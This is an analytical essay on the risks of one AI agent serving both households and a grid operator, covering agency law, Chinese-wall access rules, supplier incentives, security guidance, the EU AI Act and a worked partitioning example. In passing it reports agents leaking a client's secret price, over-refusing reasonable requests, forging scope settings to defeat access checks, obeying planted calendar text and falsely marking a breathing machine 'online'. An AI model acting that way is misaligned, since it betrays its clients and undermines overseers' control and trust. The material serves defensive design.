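The possible harm is more serious when the grid operator requests energy that the man may need to breathe. Say he has a 5-kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery at home and a breathing machine that draws 0.3 kilowatts. A full battery can run the machine for about 16.7 hours. On a hot evening, the grid operator asks for 4 kWh. If the agent sends all of it, the remaining 1 kWh can run the machine for about 3.3 hours. If the power then fails at 8 p.m., the machine will stop at about 11:20 p.m.

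| Energy sent to the grid | Energy left | Hours of breathing support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kWh | 5.0 kWh | 16.7 |
| 1.4 kWh | 3.6 kWh | 12 |
| 2.6 kWh | 2.4 kWh | 8 |
| 4.0 kWh | 1.0 kWh | 3.3 |

Real batteries lose some energy in conversion. If a tenth is lost, 1 kWh lasts three hours.

The request also comes at a bad time for him, because the operator asks for stored energy when supply is tight and a power cut is most likely. An agent that estimated his risk from the average night of the year would therefore underestimate it. Some households own a battery for these nights. Xcel offers customers in its medical programme rebates of up to $10,000 on home batteries, and CU Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out* describes the purpose as giving people time to charge devices, make a plan and get to safety.

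One way to settle the competing claims is to add them up. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the problem of serving several users as choosing the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + …

Here *U* is how well the action serves each user, and *w* is the weight that user's interests get. The formula also has hard limits, such as rules about who may see what, which no amount of benefit can override.

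A modest change in the weights, which neither the man nor the operator has seen, can switch the agent from sending all 4 kWh to sending none. Suppose each kWh is worth $2 to the operator, and the agent estimates that giving it up costs the man $1.50. With equal weights, each kWh sent is a net gain of 50 cents, so the agent sends all 4. If the man's weight is 1.5 times the operator's, his loss counts as $2.25 per kWh, so the agent sends none.

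A hard limit makes the outcome much less sensitive to the weights. If the agent must always keep enough energy for eight hours of breathing support, it can send the grid at most 2.6 kWh under any weights. The man or his doctor can set that limit without estimating what his safety is worth in dollars. They still have to choose the number of hours, and a long power cut could outlast the reserve.

### What the law expects of someone who acts for both sides

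Lawyers, brokers and estate agents faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the general principles of US agency law. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, must not deal with the principal on behalf of an opposing party, and must not use the principal's confidential information for anyone else.

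The principal can consent to an exception, but only if the agent acts in good faith, discloses every fact that would reasonably affect the decision, and deals fairly. The consent must also cover either a particular transaction or a specified type of transaction that both could expect in the ordinary course of their relationship. An agent who acts for both parties to a transaction owes each of them good faith, disclosure and fair dealing, and must tell each that the other is also a client.

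By that standard, the man should be told that his agent also works for the grid operator and that sending 4 kWh would leave him 3.3 hours. A line in the terms of service saying that the supplier "may act for other parties" would probably not be enough. His ability to consent may also change. Under the *Restatement*, an agent loses its authority once it has notice that the principal has permanently lost the capacity to decide. An agent that talks to him every morning may be the first to notice that loss.

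Disclosure can conflict with confidentiality. Suppose the agent knows from its grid work that the operator may have to cut power to the man's street tonight. He needs to know this before he gives up any of his battery's charge, but the operator shared it in confidence. A human agent would have to either get the operator's permission to tell him or stop acting for one of them. If the AI agent keeps quiet and sends the 4 kWh, it has used its position against him.

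California deals with part of this by limiting what an estate agent acting for both buyer and seller can reveal. Since 2019, according to the California Association of Realtors' *Dual Agency Disclosure Guide*, the agent has needed consent to reveal either side's finances, motives or bargaining position. This protects secrets, but each client gets less advice than their own agent would give. Maine requires a firm to disclose that its duties to each client are limited. Under the Maine Legislature's *Disclosed dual agent*, the law presumes that consent is informed if the client signs an agreement stating this and, among other things, that the firm represents two clients with adverse interests.

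However, Drouillard argues in a Canadian law journal that clients buying or selling homes rarely give informed consent to this arrangement, even when they sign, because the industry's standard forms leave them little choice. Talarico's surprise at his locked thermostat suggests that energy customers can have the same problem.

Power companies face a stricter rule under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Conduct* (2022). Staff who run a utility's transmission network must work independently of staff who sell electricity wholesale for the utility or its affiliates, and selling demand response counts as selling electricity. The utility may not use anyone as a conduit for passing unpublished network information to the sales staff. If one agent planned switching for the utility and also sold the spare capacity of household batteries for the utility's trading arm, the utility would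 struggle to show that the agent was not a conduit.

The rule still allows the two groups to exchange information needed to keep the network running or restore it, provided they record what they exchanged. It doesn't apply to the independent organisations that run the grid in some regions. The utility has to post a notice on its website when an employee moves between the two sides, but a pooled agent could make that move several times a second.

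Agency law doesn't bind software, because a computer program cannot legally be an agent, even if it acts as an intermediary (Kleinberger, 2011). Any duties would fall on a person or company, most plausibly the supplier, and only if a court found that the party had agreed to act on the customer's behalf. A supplier's terms could deny this, so the *Restatement* is more useful for deciding what customers should demand than for predicting what they could win in court.

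If a court did treat the supplier as an agent, running a separate copy for each client might not free it from these duties. In *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker Residential Brokerage Co.* (2016), one firm represented both the buyer and the seller of a luxury house through different salespeople. The buyer sued after discovering that the advertised floor area differed from the figure on the building permit. California's Supreme Court held that the seller's salesman, although he had worked only with the seller, owed the buyer the same duty as the firm to find out and disclose such facts. The ruling rests on California property law, but a supplier with one copy in the home and another in the control room would be in a similar position.

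### Whether a model can keep two clients apart

To meet these duties, an agent must keep track of whose secrets it holds and whose instructions it should follow. Yang and colleagues point out that developers train language models to serve one user at a time. Even when several people take part, the software usually labels their messages with names but feeds them to the model as if they all came from one user.

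One study tested 26 models on three tasks: following conflicting instructions from people of different rank, guarding information such as a salary database, and arranging meetings. The models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. These tests had clear rules about who outranked whom and who could see what. No such ranking exists between the man and the grid operator, so an agent serving both would have a harder job.

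Giving each side its own agent removes the divided loyalty, but an agent can still act against its client's interests. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies agents that represent one person while talking to someone with opposing interests. In one example, a woman selling a car tells her agent to keep her $12,000 minimum secret. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, and the agent tells him. He then offers $11,500, and the agent accepts and mentions that she seems keen to sell.

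Nine of the 13 models failed in no more than about 20% of cases. Three failed in 54% to 75%, mainly because they refused reasonable requests, including ones from their own client. Li and Shi tried better instructions and further training, but found that changes that reduced leaks also increased refusals. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills by phone, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem. The man's agent could tell the utility's agent how little battery he could manage with, or refuse to tell his daughter how much is left.

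### The Brewer-Nash model

A more reliable approach is to never let an agent see both sides' secrets. Financial firms have long done this with staff who advise competing companies. Brewer and Nash's 1989 paper, *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned the practice into rules a computer can enforce.

The system sorts files by company and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A new analyst can open any company's files. Once she reads Oil Company A's files, the system permanently blocks her from Oil Company B's, but she can still read Bank A's because banks are in a different class. Since the restriction depends on what she has already read, the system has to keep a record of everyone's past access.

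A second rule covers leaks through a third party. Suppose one analyst reads the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, while another reads those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's file, the second can read them. Brewer and Nash forbid anyone to write to one company's files if they can read another company's confidential data. Information can still circulate if it is disguised well enough to hide which company it came from.

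Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that this was unworkable, because an analyst who has read two companies' files, even an oil company's and a bank's, can no longer write anything at all. He attributed the problem to treating people and programs alike. A dishonest analyst can always leak a secret by telephone, so the firm has to trust her anyway. The computer system needs to stop a corrupted program from leaking secrets without her knowledge. Confining each running program to one company is enough to do this, and the analyst can still work for both clients by using a separate running program for each.

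A household and a grid operator bargain over the same electricity but are not competitors, so a designer would have to put them in the same conflict class deliberately. One copy of the agent could then read the man's data and another the operator's. If 1,000 homes bargained with the operator and with one another, the system would need 1,001 separate copies, which is routine for software, though a firm could hardly hire that many analysts.

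Brewer and Nash warned against letting one person bypass the wall by using two programs, since she would remember what she had read in the first. A model copy that starts with an empty memory doesn't have this problem, so the wall can work better for software than for people. If copies share a memory, though, they should be recorded as one analyst who has read everything in that memory.

Both clients' agents can share weights without breaching the wall, as long as the supplier hasn't trained them on either client's confidential data. If the supplier trains the shared weights on the operator's outage plans, those plans have shaped every copy, including the one in the man's home. Sanitising the training data would help only if nobody could then recover the plans from the model's answers.

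The grid operator needs to know how much energy is available but not why, so the man's copy of the agent could report "2.6 kWh" and leave out the breathing machine. Even this reveals a little, since a home that always holds back 2.4 kWh is probably reserving it for something important. The operator could ask for one total covering several hundred homes, but it would still need to know which part of the network those homes are in.

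The wall controls information, but it can't make the agents loyal. An agent can favour the wrong side without knowing any secrets. Training may have made the model too ready to agree, much as warmth training made models more likely to accept users' mistakes. If so, the man's copy may give in to the operator's first request. The operator's copy would have the same weakness, but that won't help the man if the operator is the one making the requests.

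### The supplier's own interest

The supplier wrote both agents and can profit from what they agree to. Suppose it earns 10 cents for every kWh that its household agents send to the grid. Sending 4 kWh instead of 2.6 from the man's battery brings in an extra 14 cents. Across a million similar homes, that is $140,000 in one evening. If the supplier keeps whichever version of the model earns more, the agents may gradually come to neglect their users even if nobody at the company orders it.

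Evidence from shopping suggests that such steering can work. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose an e-book. People picked randomly chosen sponsored titles substantially more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they appeared among ordinary search results. When the researchers offered participants $1 in place of their book, they found no significant sign that the persuaded group valued theirs less. The experiments therefore don't show that persuasion left people worse off, and a disappointing e-book is a much smaller loss than an empty battery.

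Users can sometimes protect themselves by asking for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user's request of about thirty tokens removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, although this remedy didn't apply to harmful sponsored products. The man also can't ask for a comparison if the agent makes the battery decision while he is asleep.

Separate copies, memories and logins don't change the supplier's incentive, because the same supplier still serves both sides. Agency law addresses that incentive more directly. Under the *Restatement*, an agent must not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with its work for a principal, unless the principal gives informed consent. A contract could apply the same principle by paying the supplier a flat fee, so that it earns just as much when the battery stays full. If each side used a different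 supplier, the maker of the man's agent wouldn't work for the operator, though it could have other sponsors.

### Whether one agent could find better trades

There is a reasonable case for letting one agent see both sides. Suppose the man would sell 2 kWh for anything above $1, and the operator would pay up to $3. Any price in between leaves both better off. But if his agent demands $3.50 to get a good deal and the operator's agent offers at most 80 cents, no trade happens and they lose a combined gain of $2. A shared agent that knew both limits would never miss that trade.

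The agent would still have to choose the price. At $1.10 the man gains 10 cents and the operator $1.90, and at $2.90 the gains are reversed. Either price leaves both better off than no trade. Because the agent knows both clients' limits, it can find a deal, but it can also give nearly all the benefit to whichever client it favours, and neither client can tell without seeing the other's limit.

A fixed rule, such as splitting the difference, would remove that discretion. If both sides report their true limits of $1 and $3, the price is $2. But if the man claims his limit is $2, the price rises to $2.50, so he has a reason to exaggerate. The operator likewise has a reason to claim that it will pay only $1.50. If both make these claims, the agent finds no price that both would accept, and the $2 gain is lost again. A shared agent does better than two separate ones only if people tell it the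 truth, or if it can find out the truth by reading the battery level and the breathing machine.

*Harness-MU* (2026) proposes that an agent with several users should not increase their combined benefit by leaking one user's private information to someone without permission to see it. This rule would prevent some good trades unless the agent asked for permission first. But without a rule like this, people would learn that what they told the agent could be used against them, and they would tell it less.

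Separate agents may also get better at finding these deals as models improve, so a shared agent may have less to add. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models acted as buyers and sellers who didn't know each other's private information. More capable models captured more of the possible gain and signed fewer contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

The two agents don't need to hold a conversation, either. The negotiators in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) make structured offers and also talk in ordinary language, but for the battery, the agents could exchange only an amount, a time and a price. That would leave less room for pressure or accidental leaks, and none for planted text like the meeting title that switched on a boiler.

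Many of the best trades don't require secret information. On a hot day, the man's agent could cool the house at 3 p.m., when power is plentiful, and use less air conditioning at 6. He would stay comfortable, and the operator would get its reduction in demand. A published price that rises at 6 p.m. would be enough for an agent working only for him to do this, because it would save him money.

Sometimes the operator does need to know something private. After a power cut, it could restore the man's street sooner if it knew about his breathing machine, and he would probably be glad to tell it. A shared agent could pass this on, but he could also report it on a form. Xcel already learns about customers like him through its medical programme, without its software running their homes.

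## What security agencies and the EU AI Act require

The man and the grid operator can agree on how much of his battery to share, but many people outside that agreement also depend on the grid. Governments have begun to publish rules and advice that would protect them. Security agencies have mostly issued voluntary advice, but the EU AI Act is law. A company that breaks its rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

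### The May 2026 guidance on agents

Six agencies from five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. They sort the risks of agents into five groups, and a pooled agent could face all of them.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job needs, as when a calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings. Design and configuration risks include weak boundaries between agents, which let an attacker who has compromised one move on to the next. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. For example, an agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which can spread errors or overload the whole system. Accountability risks arise when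 several agents each make part of a decision and their separate logs don't show which one caused a mistake.

Four of the agencies' recommendations apply directly to pooling. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They advise developers to build separate agents for different functions and control what passes between them. They also advise operators to put high-risk agents in distinct domains, so that a failure in one part of the system cannot spread far.

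A single agent that ordered groceries and changed a grid's outage schedule would go against all of this. But a supplier could follow the advice on separation by running two agents on the same weights, each with its own identity, tools and memory. The agencies discuss agents that trust one another too much, but not agents that make the same mistakes because they run on the same model. Separating the agents this way would not prevent the clock error that affects both the breathing machine and the switching plan.

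The agencies suggest having redundant agents validate one another's outputs. They advise that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve actions with high stakes. They don't ask for the approving agents to use different models, an omission that matters more here than in the rest of their advice. A utility could follow the advice with three copies of one model and get little more protection than one copy provides.

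### How agents can be both low-risk and mission-critical

*Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) advises using agents only for low-risk tasks, which is hard to reconcile with its opening statement that agents "support mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, last modified in September, still contains both statements.

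They are easier to reconcile if criticality depends on the function an agent performs, since a utility has plenty of low-risk work. But that reading doesn't fit "mission-critical", and it doesn't explain why the agencies also give advice about high-risk agents and high-stakes actions. The agencies may be recommending limits while accepting that many organisations will exceed them. A utility that already has an agent drafting switching plans can't tell whether the agencies want it to stop using the agent or to add safeguards.

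The agencies advise operators to classify tasks by rating each action's possible impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it. Drafting a switching plan is easy to reverse until a dispatcher acts on it, whereas energising a line with a crew on it is not. People must also decide in advance which actions need human approval, rather than leave that decision to the agent.

### Language models and control equipment

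In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published more specific advice for operational technology (OT). CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because they can invent plausible but false information.

The agencies place AI within the Purdue model, a common way of dividing industrial computers into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, the controllers that run them at level 1, and control-room screens at level 2. Level 3 covers systems that supervise a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are office and business networks. According to CISA, levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models, such as one that recognises the vibration of a failing bearing. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes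 using data exported from the lower levels.

The agencies recommend that the plant push that data out, so that the AI system never needs standing access to the OT network. This resembles the one-way links at nuclear plants, although software that pushes data is a weaker barrier than a one-way fibre. The agencies also want operators to limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, and to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation.

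The December principles address one risk of shared weights: a model trained on plant measurements, such as voltages or flow rates, may retain traces of that data long after the measurements would otherwise have lost their value. A supplier that trained its household model on a utility's data could therefore spread information about the grid to millions of homes. The principles also warn that models may drift or invent facts, but not that the same fault may affect a model's other customers on the same day.

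The agencies are more thorough about suppliers. They say operators should write contracts that make vendors disclose which products contain AI, where the models run and how the vendors use operational data. Vendors should also warn customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice. Operators should ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection and control when its AI features are on. With terms like these, a grid operator could learn that its planning tool runs on the same servers as a household assistant, which it might otherwise discover only during an outage.

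### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, describes how to divide a network. The operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones. The communication routes between zones are called conduits, and the operator has to identify and protect each one. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources and detailed knowledge of control systems.

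A grid operator might put its breaker controllers in one zone, its office computers in a second, and the supplier's cloud, where the agent runs, in a third. One conduit could carry breaker positions from the controllers to the office, and another could connect the office and the cloud. With no conduit from the cloud to the controllers, the agent couldn't send commands directly to a breaker. An attacker coming from the cloud would have to go through the office and find a way from there to the controllers.

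The standard requires business systems and control equipment to be in separate zones. Safety equipment must also have its own zone, or the operator must treat everything that shares its zone as safety-related. IEC 61508 applies much the same rule to shared computers.

As with messages into a reactor's protection system, a conduit can limit the form of a message but can't guarantee that its contents are correct. The method also covers only connections, so two copies of one model in unconnected zones look separate on the zone diagram even though they share the same weights.

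### What to do when an agent oversteps

Most of this advice is about prevention, but in October 2026 three US agencies published guidance on handling incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. It defines "super intelligence" broadly enough to cover any highly capable agent built from a generative model and software that gives it tools.

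The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the limits on its task. One example they give is manipulating physical equipment without authority. Organisations should also look for near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents.

The word "uninstructed" means that NIST, NSA and CISA don't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that obeys planted text has received an instruction, even though it came from an attacker. The same applies to a backdoor that somebody deliberately built into a model. The calendar invitation that switched on a boiler would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which existing procedures cover. An agent that falsely marked a breathing machine as "online" to finish its task might count as a control incident, because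 it would have disabled the alarm that people relied on. A grid operator needs plans for both kinds of incident, since it may not know at first which one it has.

Several of the practices go further than the May guidance. Operators should assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. Where possible, they should run agents on infrastructure that is discarded after a single task, and let agents communicate only through intended channels. They should restrict network access to a list of approved destinations and route it through a monitored gateway. They should also look for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model where nobody is watching.

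Another practice is to build a way to stop an agent quickly, but this is a problem for a pooled agent if the supplier can only stop the whole service. If a household copy started contacting websites it had no reason to visit, stopping the service would contain the problem, but the dispatcher would lose her planning agent and nobody would be watching the man's breathing machine. The supplier would also have to verify that the problem was contained before restarting, which could take days. These consequences might make it hesitate to stop the service at all. The supplier needs a separate switch for each role, and a simple alarm for the breathing machine that works while the agent is off.

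Reporting raises a similar difficulty. The agencies advise coordinating with affected parties after an incident, but a supplier might not count a grid operator as affected by an incident in a household. If the cause was in the model's weights, the operator's agent would have the same fault, and the operator would not have been warned.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but they "may also apply to deployers". NSA (2026) went further in its press release and urged all organisations that use such systems to adopt them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

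### When a general agent becomes high-risk in Europe

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems largely by their intended use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

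It is unclear whether an agent that drafts switching plans meets this description. A wrong line in a plan can kill a repair worker, which suggests that it does. But the Act's introductory text says these components directly protect infrastructure or people and aren't necessary for the system to work, and gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. A utility could argue that its agent helps run the grid and doesn't protect anyone. It could also claim an exemption for AI that only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence a decision, though that argument gets weaker the more often dispatchers approve the plans unchanged.

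If the agent is high-risk, most of the duties fall on its provider, roughly the company that develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, whereas an aircraft maker has to convince a certification authority. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of learning of it. The deployer, the organisation using the system, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping logs.

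Under Article 25, these duties can pass to an organisation that changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk, because that organisation then becomes the system's provider. A utility could do this without writing any software, by giving its AI office assistant a safety job that the supplier never intended.

| How the utility gets its agent | Who has the provider's duties | Help the supplier owes under Article 25 |
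|---|---|---|
| The supplier sells it for grid safety | The supplier | Not needed, since the supplier is the provider |
| The utility gives a general agent a grid safety job | The utility | Information and reasonable technical access |
| The same, but the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk uses | The utility | None |

In the last case, the utility has to answer for the accuracy of a model it can't inspect. It could still get some basic information, because makers of general-purpose models generally owe documentation to companies that build on them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a poor fit. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, and users may not know about those weaknesses. The paper proposes keeping the user primarily responsible, but giving developers and the companies in between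 a share of responsibility that matches what they know and can control. With a pooled agent, for example, only the supplier would know if last week's update included a million household conversations.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. A utility that installs a planning agent before that date may therefore have a reason to avoid redesigning it, even if that would make it safer.

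### Whether the Act reaches the household side

Ordering groceries isn't on the Act's high-risk list, and the man has no duties under the Act when he uses an agent for purely personal purposes. It is less clear how the rules apply when the agent monitors his breathing machine. Software sold to monitor a patient's breathing would normally be a medical device, subject to separate safety rules. A general assistant that his daughter sets up to do this probably wouldn't count as one, because medical device law also depends on what the maker intended.

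If the grid use is high-risk and the household use is unregulated, the Act still covers the memory and weights they share, through the obligations of the grid system's provider. If a household coupon can alter the outage schedule through shared memory, the grid system isn't adequately protected against attack, and its provider has to fix that. If the supplier retrains the shared weights on household conversations and the grid agent becomes less accurate, the grid system's provider has to address that too. A change that affects compliance and that the original assessment didn't foresee requires a new assessment.

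None of this obliges anyone to make the household agent safer. The provider of the grid system can cut the link, demand better terms or choose another model. But if the provider is a utility that depends on a general supplier, it may not be able to do any of these quickly and may never hear about the retraining.

The classification also depends on whether the agent counts as one AI system or two. If a supplier sold a single agent for both jobs, the whole agent would probably be high-risk, because one of its intended uses is high-risk. If it sold two products that ran on the same weights and servers, only the grid product would be high-risk. The AI Act lets a supplier treat the products as separate without proving that they are technically independent, which IEC 61508 would require.

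The Act also has rules that apply to weights however the customer uses them. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document their models. Makers of the most capable ones also have to test for and reduce systemic risks, including harms that can spread at scale through the companies using a model. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These rules come closest to treating shared weights as a common cause of failure, but they apply to the model in general, and a maker could comply without testing how household training affects switching plans.

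The five instruments therefore cover different parts of a pooled agent:

| Instrument | Shared parts it deals with | What it leaves largely open |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | Identity, memory, tools, server load | Separate agents that run on the same weights |
| CISA | Connections to the plant, data kept in weights, supplier contracts | One mistake affecting household and plant work together |
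| IEC 62443 | Networks, servers, logins | The same weights in two zones |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Tools, links between agents, copying of weights | Incidents that start with planted text |
| EU AI Act | Weights, and anything that affects a high-risk system | Household products, and many utilities relying on one supplier |

Dependence on a common supplier is the hardest of these to deal with, because utilities can each choose sensibly and still all choose the same company. Contracts and security checks help a utility judge whether a supplier is trustworthy. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the NSA and its allies have also issued separate advice on AI supply chains, which includes keeping an incident response plan. But a trustworthy supplier can still have an outage. Britain's direct oversight of the cloud companies that banks depend on is closer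 to what this problem needs.

### What strict limits cost

A utility could fairly object that limiting agents to low-risk work gives up benefits. If an agent saved as much time per plan as the Yalong River company reports for its model, a control room that prepared 20 plans a week would save about 17 to 37 hours a week, minus the time people spend checking the plans. Faster planning can also protect people, for example if it restores power to a hospital sooner.

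The agencies acknowledge that AI can save money and improve decisions. CISA and its partners give an invented example of an operator that wants to use AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Because these are targets for a fictional project, they provide little evidence of what real operators would lose.

They also offer little support for pooling. A model that predicts generator failures needs sensor readings and maintenance records, and access to people's calendars would not improve its predictions. A planning agent would save the same hours if it ran on separate servers with its own identity and memory. The utility would pay more for this and might wait longer for the newest model, but it would keep most of the benefit. Strict separation would mainly eliminate the supplier's saving from running everything together, some of which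 may reach customers through lower prices.

The objection is stronger against the limit on tasks. The May guidance allows operators to start with low-risk work and expand an agent's access as they learn how it behaves, but it doesn't say how much evidence is enough. An aircraft supplier knows which evidence it needs before its software can do level A work. A utility has no comparable standard, so even if its agent has drafted a thousand good switching plans, it can't show that the agent is ready for more, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. For now, the agencies want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

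## A shared agent partitioned step by step

The security agencies advise separating agents but leave the details to suppliers. To see what separation involves, suppose a provider called Fernhill sells one agent to a home-care service and to the regional grid operator that supplies the clients' streets. Fernhill and all the figures about it are invented. The man with the breathing machine is one of 1,000 home-care clients who depend on one. At first, Fernhill's agent has one set of weights, one login and one memory, and can act for both customers.

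### Rating the five functions

The agent does three jobs for the home-care service and two for the grid operator. The ratings below use a four-point scale of 1 (inconvenience), 2 (lost money or time), 3 (hospital stay) and 4 (death).

| Function | What the agent does | What a failure could cause | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Books clinic visits and carers | The man misses a routine check-up | 1 |
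| Maintenance orders | Tells grid crews which equipment to inspect | A worn transformer fails early | 2 |
| Medication reminders | Tells clients when to take each drug | The man takes a double dose | 3 |
| Home backup power | Decides when the home battery charges, sells power and runs the breathing machine | The machine stops during a power cut | 4 |
| Feeder switching | Opens and closes switches on feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to nearby streets | A repair crew touches a live line | 4 |

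The home-care service has one of the two most critical functions, and the grid operator has one that is less critical than a pill reminder. Splitting the agent into a household half and a grid half would therefore still leave the appointment booker sharing everything with the battery.

The two level 4 functions also depend on each other outside the agent. A switching mistake can cut the power to the man's street, and his battery is meant to protect him in an outage. If the same fault causes the mistake and drains the battery, the failure is much like one in a reactor where a stuck sensor both starts an emergency and hides it.

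### Finding every shared layer

Fernhill can start its list with weights, servers, identity, memory, tools and the supplier. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by five boundaries, which lie between the agent and its user, its tools, the actions it carries out, other agents and outside content. Checking each boundary adds another item to Fernhill's list, the software that turns the model's output into actions. The five boundaries don't include the weights or the servers, so Fernhill needs both lists.

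| Shared layer | How a household problem could affect feeder switching |
|---|---|
| Weights | Training on household chats makes the model too ready to agree with a dispatcher |
| Servers | A rush of household requests delays a switching command |
| Agent software and instructions | A change that makes the agent retry failed bookings also makes it retry a failed switch |
| Identity | A thief with the home-care key opens a feeder |
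| Memory | A false note from a web page marks a live line as dead |
| Tools | A tampered calendar tool returns text that the agent obeys |
| Updates | One faulty release reaches both jobs on the same day |
| Supplier | A dispute over household fees leads Fernhill to suspend the whole service |

### What the assurance rule forces

Fernhill can't show that its five functions are independent, so under the IEC 61508 rule for shared platforms, all five and every layer they share would have to meet level 4. A change to how the agent books a haircut would need the same evidence as a change to how it opens a feeder.

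Fernhill can avoid this for most layers by separating them. The appointment booker can return to level 1 once it has its own key, memory, tools and reserved computing, and Fernhill has shown that it can't disturb the other functions. Separation doesn't solve the problem of the weights, because engineers can't currently prove that any large language model will always switch feeders safely, even one that only the grid operator uses. Under the rule, Fernhill must therefore also move the final decision in both level 4 functions from the model to something engineers can verify.

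Aircraft already have an arrangement like this. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes an autopilot certified to level A that takes steering commands from a flight guidance system certified only to level C, because the guidance system is too complex to certify any higher. The whole flight control system still has to meet level A, so its safety can't depend on those commands being correct.

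### Four designs compared

Fernhill could choose among several designs between sharing everything and sharing almost nothing. Each design in this table also prevents the failures listed in the rows above it.

| Design | Failures it stops | Failures it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully pooled | None that cross between jobs | All of those in the previous table | Lowest |
| Same service, separate identities and memories | Stolen household keys reaching the grid, false notes crossing over, most planted text | Outages, queues, faulty updates, errors in the weights | Low, but each job loses some useful context |
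| Separate deployment of the same weights | Shared outages and overloads, and same-day updates if the operator freezes its version | Errors in the weights, attacks that work on every copy | Moderate, because reserved servers sit idle and fixes arrive later |
| A different model plus a non-AI protective layer | Many errors in the weights, and dangerous commands that the layer's rules cover | Errors common to both models, false data that both use, dangers nobody wrote a rule for | Highest, with two models to test and rules to maintain |

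Separate identities help only if neither key can reach the other customer's data. In many shared services, a program names the customer whose data it wants, and the service checks that the program's key covers that customer. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with language-model agents whose keys covered several customers. Given a plausible pretext, the agents asked for data outside their task in 26 of 41 trials. The service granted all 26 requests because each passed the check.

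The researchers then removed the customer's name from the request format, and the service used verified credentials to determine whose data to return. Agents could no longer specify another customer in a request, but in 12 of 56 trials they got around this by forging the setting that defined their scope. Fernhill would therefore have to store that setting where the agent can't change it.

Running the same weights on separate servers has a different weakness, because a fault in the weights would be in every copy. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry about common-cause failure is a software fault present in every identical copy.

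### How much common-cause risk is left

The beta factor gives a rough estimate of how often a switching mistake and an empty battery would coincide. Suppose that on a hot evening, the agent cuts the power to a given client's street with probability 0.001 and leaves that client's battery too low with the same probability. With 20 hot evenings a year and 1,000 clients, there are 20,000 chances a year for both to happen to the same client. If the failures were independent, they would coincide about once in 50 years.

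Now assume that out of every 100 failures of either function, 20 have a cause that also makes the other fail. Ten of these come through the shared identity or memory, five from the servers, four from the weights, and one from something outside the agent, such as a wrong weather forecast. Each design removes some of these causes:

| Design | Beta factor | Double failures per million chances | Double failures per year |
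|---|---|---|---|
| Fully pooled | 20% | 201 | 4.0 |
| Separate identities and memories | 10% | 101 | 2.0 |
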